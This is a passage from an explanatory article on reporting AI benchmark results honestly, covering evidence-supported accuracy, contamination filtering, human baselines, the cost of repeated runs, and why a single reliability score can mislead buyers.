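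A report can state how often a model supports its answers with the right evidence, instead of making a general claim about whether the model can be trusted. Gemini answered 78.9% of the answerable questions correctly and gave all the right pages and facts for 58% of those correct answers. It therefore gave correct, fully supported answers to roughly 46% of the answerable questions. The 46% is more useful than the 78.9% to anyone who has to check the source of each figure.

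The press release should also describe the documents, which were English web PDFs of 35 to 100 pages, with no poor scans or highly specialised files.

The makers discarded questions that any of six models could answer without the document, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was not one of the six. Gemini's score without the documents would show whether it could guess the answers to some of the remaining questions. The filter may also have slightly favoured Gemini over GPT-5.4, which was one of the six, because it removed the questions that GPT-5.4 could answer without the document.

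There is no proper human baseline. Senior reviewers changed 3.7% of the annotators' draft answers, which suggests that careful people would score well above 78.9%. But annotators could consult another model's output while checking their work, so the 3.7% revision rate is too uncertain a basis for publishing a human score.

A company could publish the result like this:

> Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 78.9% of 730 questions about long English PDFs from the web, give or take at least 3 percentage points. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 76.0%, may be due to chance. Gemini cited all the right pages and facts for 58% of its correct answers, and declined to answer about three-quarters of the questions whose answers were not in the documents. The test left out poor scans and highly specialised files and did not measure whether the model would give the same answers if asked again,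 so it does not show that the model is reliable enough for legal, financial or medical decisions.

The statement is much longer than the headline, but each sentence makes sense on its own. A journalist who copies only the first sentence will still tell readers how large the test was, what kind of document it used and that the lead is uncertain.

### Do readers take notice of caveats?

People often ignore even prominent warnings. The Kenyan clinical officers had to acknowledge each red warning from their AI tool, yet they ignored nearly a quarter of those that experts reviewed. A buyer skimming a product page has even less reason to stop at a caveat. This is a good argument for putting a score and its limits in the same sentence, where the limits are harder to skip or cut.

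Some evidence suggests that readers want clearer reports. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including evaluators, engineers and policy staff. All the policy staff wanted clear conclusions, because they have little time to piece together technical details. Feedback on the new format was generally positive, and one participant called the time it saved "huge".

But readers can like a format and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. The researchers still plan systematic user studies. A useful one would give some purchasing staff the original headline and others the three-sentence statement, then ask both groups questions with known answers, such as whether the test included poor scans. It should also include a model with strong evidence for a particular use, because otherwise a format that made readers distrust every model would appear to work.

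### What would fuller reporting cost?

Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists take effort, duplicate work across teams and have rarely been widely adopted. Their system fills in most entries automatically from existing databases, but it can't supply unpublished information, so developers still have to record their settings.

Many of the missing results take almost no extra work to produce, because anyone with the mark for each question can calculate intervals, run paired tests and break down results by field. The NIST draft already suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, according to a letter from Princeton researchers, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

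Repeating runs adds expense, but often much less than writing the benchmark. Running all 13 models once on Legal Research Bench cost about $9,350, so four more runs would cost about $37,400. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the attorneys' time for writing the questions would have cost about $330,000. A smaller team could rerun a random sample of 100 questions and publish how much the scores on them vary between runs.

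Human baselines vary more in the time they take. The DocScope annotators spent 260 hours on about 1,300 questions, or 12 minutes each, so a new reader could answer 100 of them in about 20 hours. A lawyer who needed two hours for each legal research question would take 200 hours to answer 100. For a benchmark like that, it would be reasonable to publish the model's results first and state plainly that there is no human score yet.

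### Would a reliability score solve the problem?

A single reliability score would be easier to publish than a dozen separate results, but readers could overread it as they overread accuracy. A number labelled "reliability" could reflect whatever its makers found easiest to measure, just as some of the general abilities Kearns examined mainly reflected model size.

Averaging can also hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose one system scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.50 for predictability, while another scores 0.80 on all three. Both average 0.80. A law firm that plans to check only low-confidence answers should avoid the first system, because its confidence is a poor indicator of which answers are wrong.

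In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers ask publishers to report a separate score on each dimension, along with the worst outcomes and the range of severity, and to state whether a claim assumes that a person will check the output. A buyer comparing 20 models may find so many figures unmanageable. The buyer can set a minimum for each dimension that matters to the job, discard the models that fall short, and then compare the rest on accuracy.
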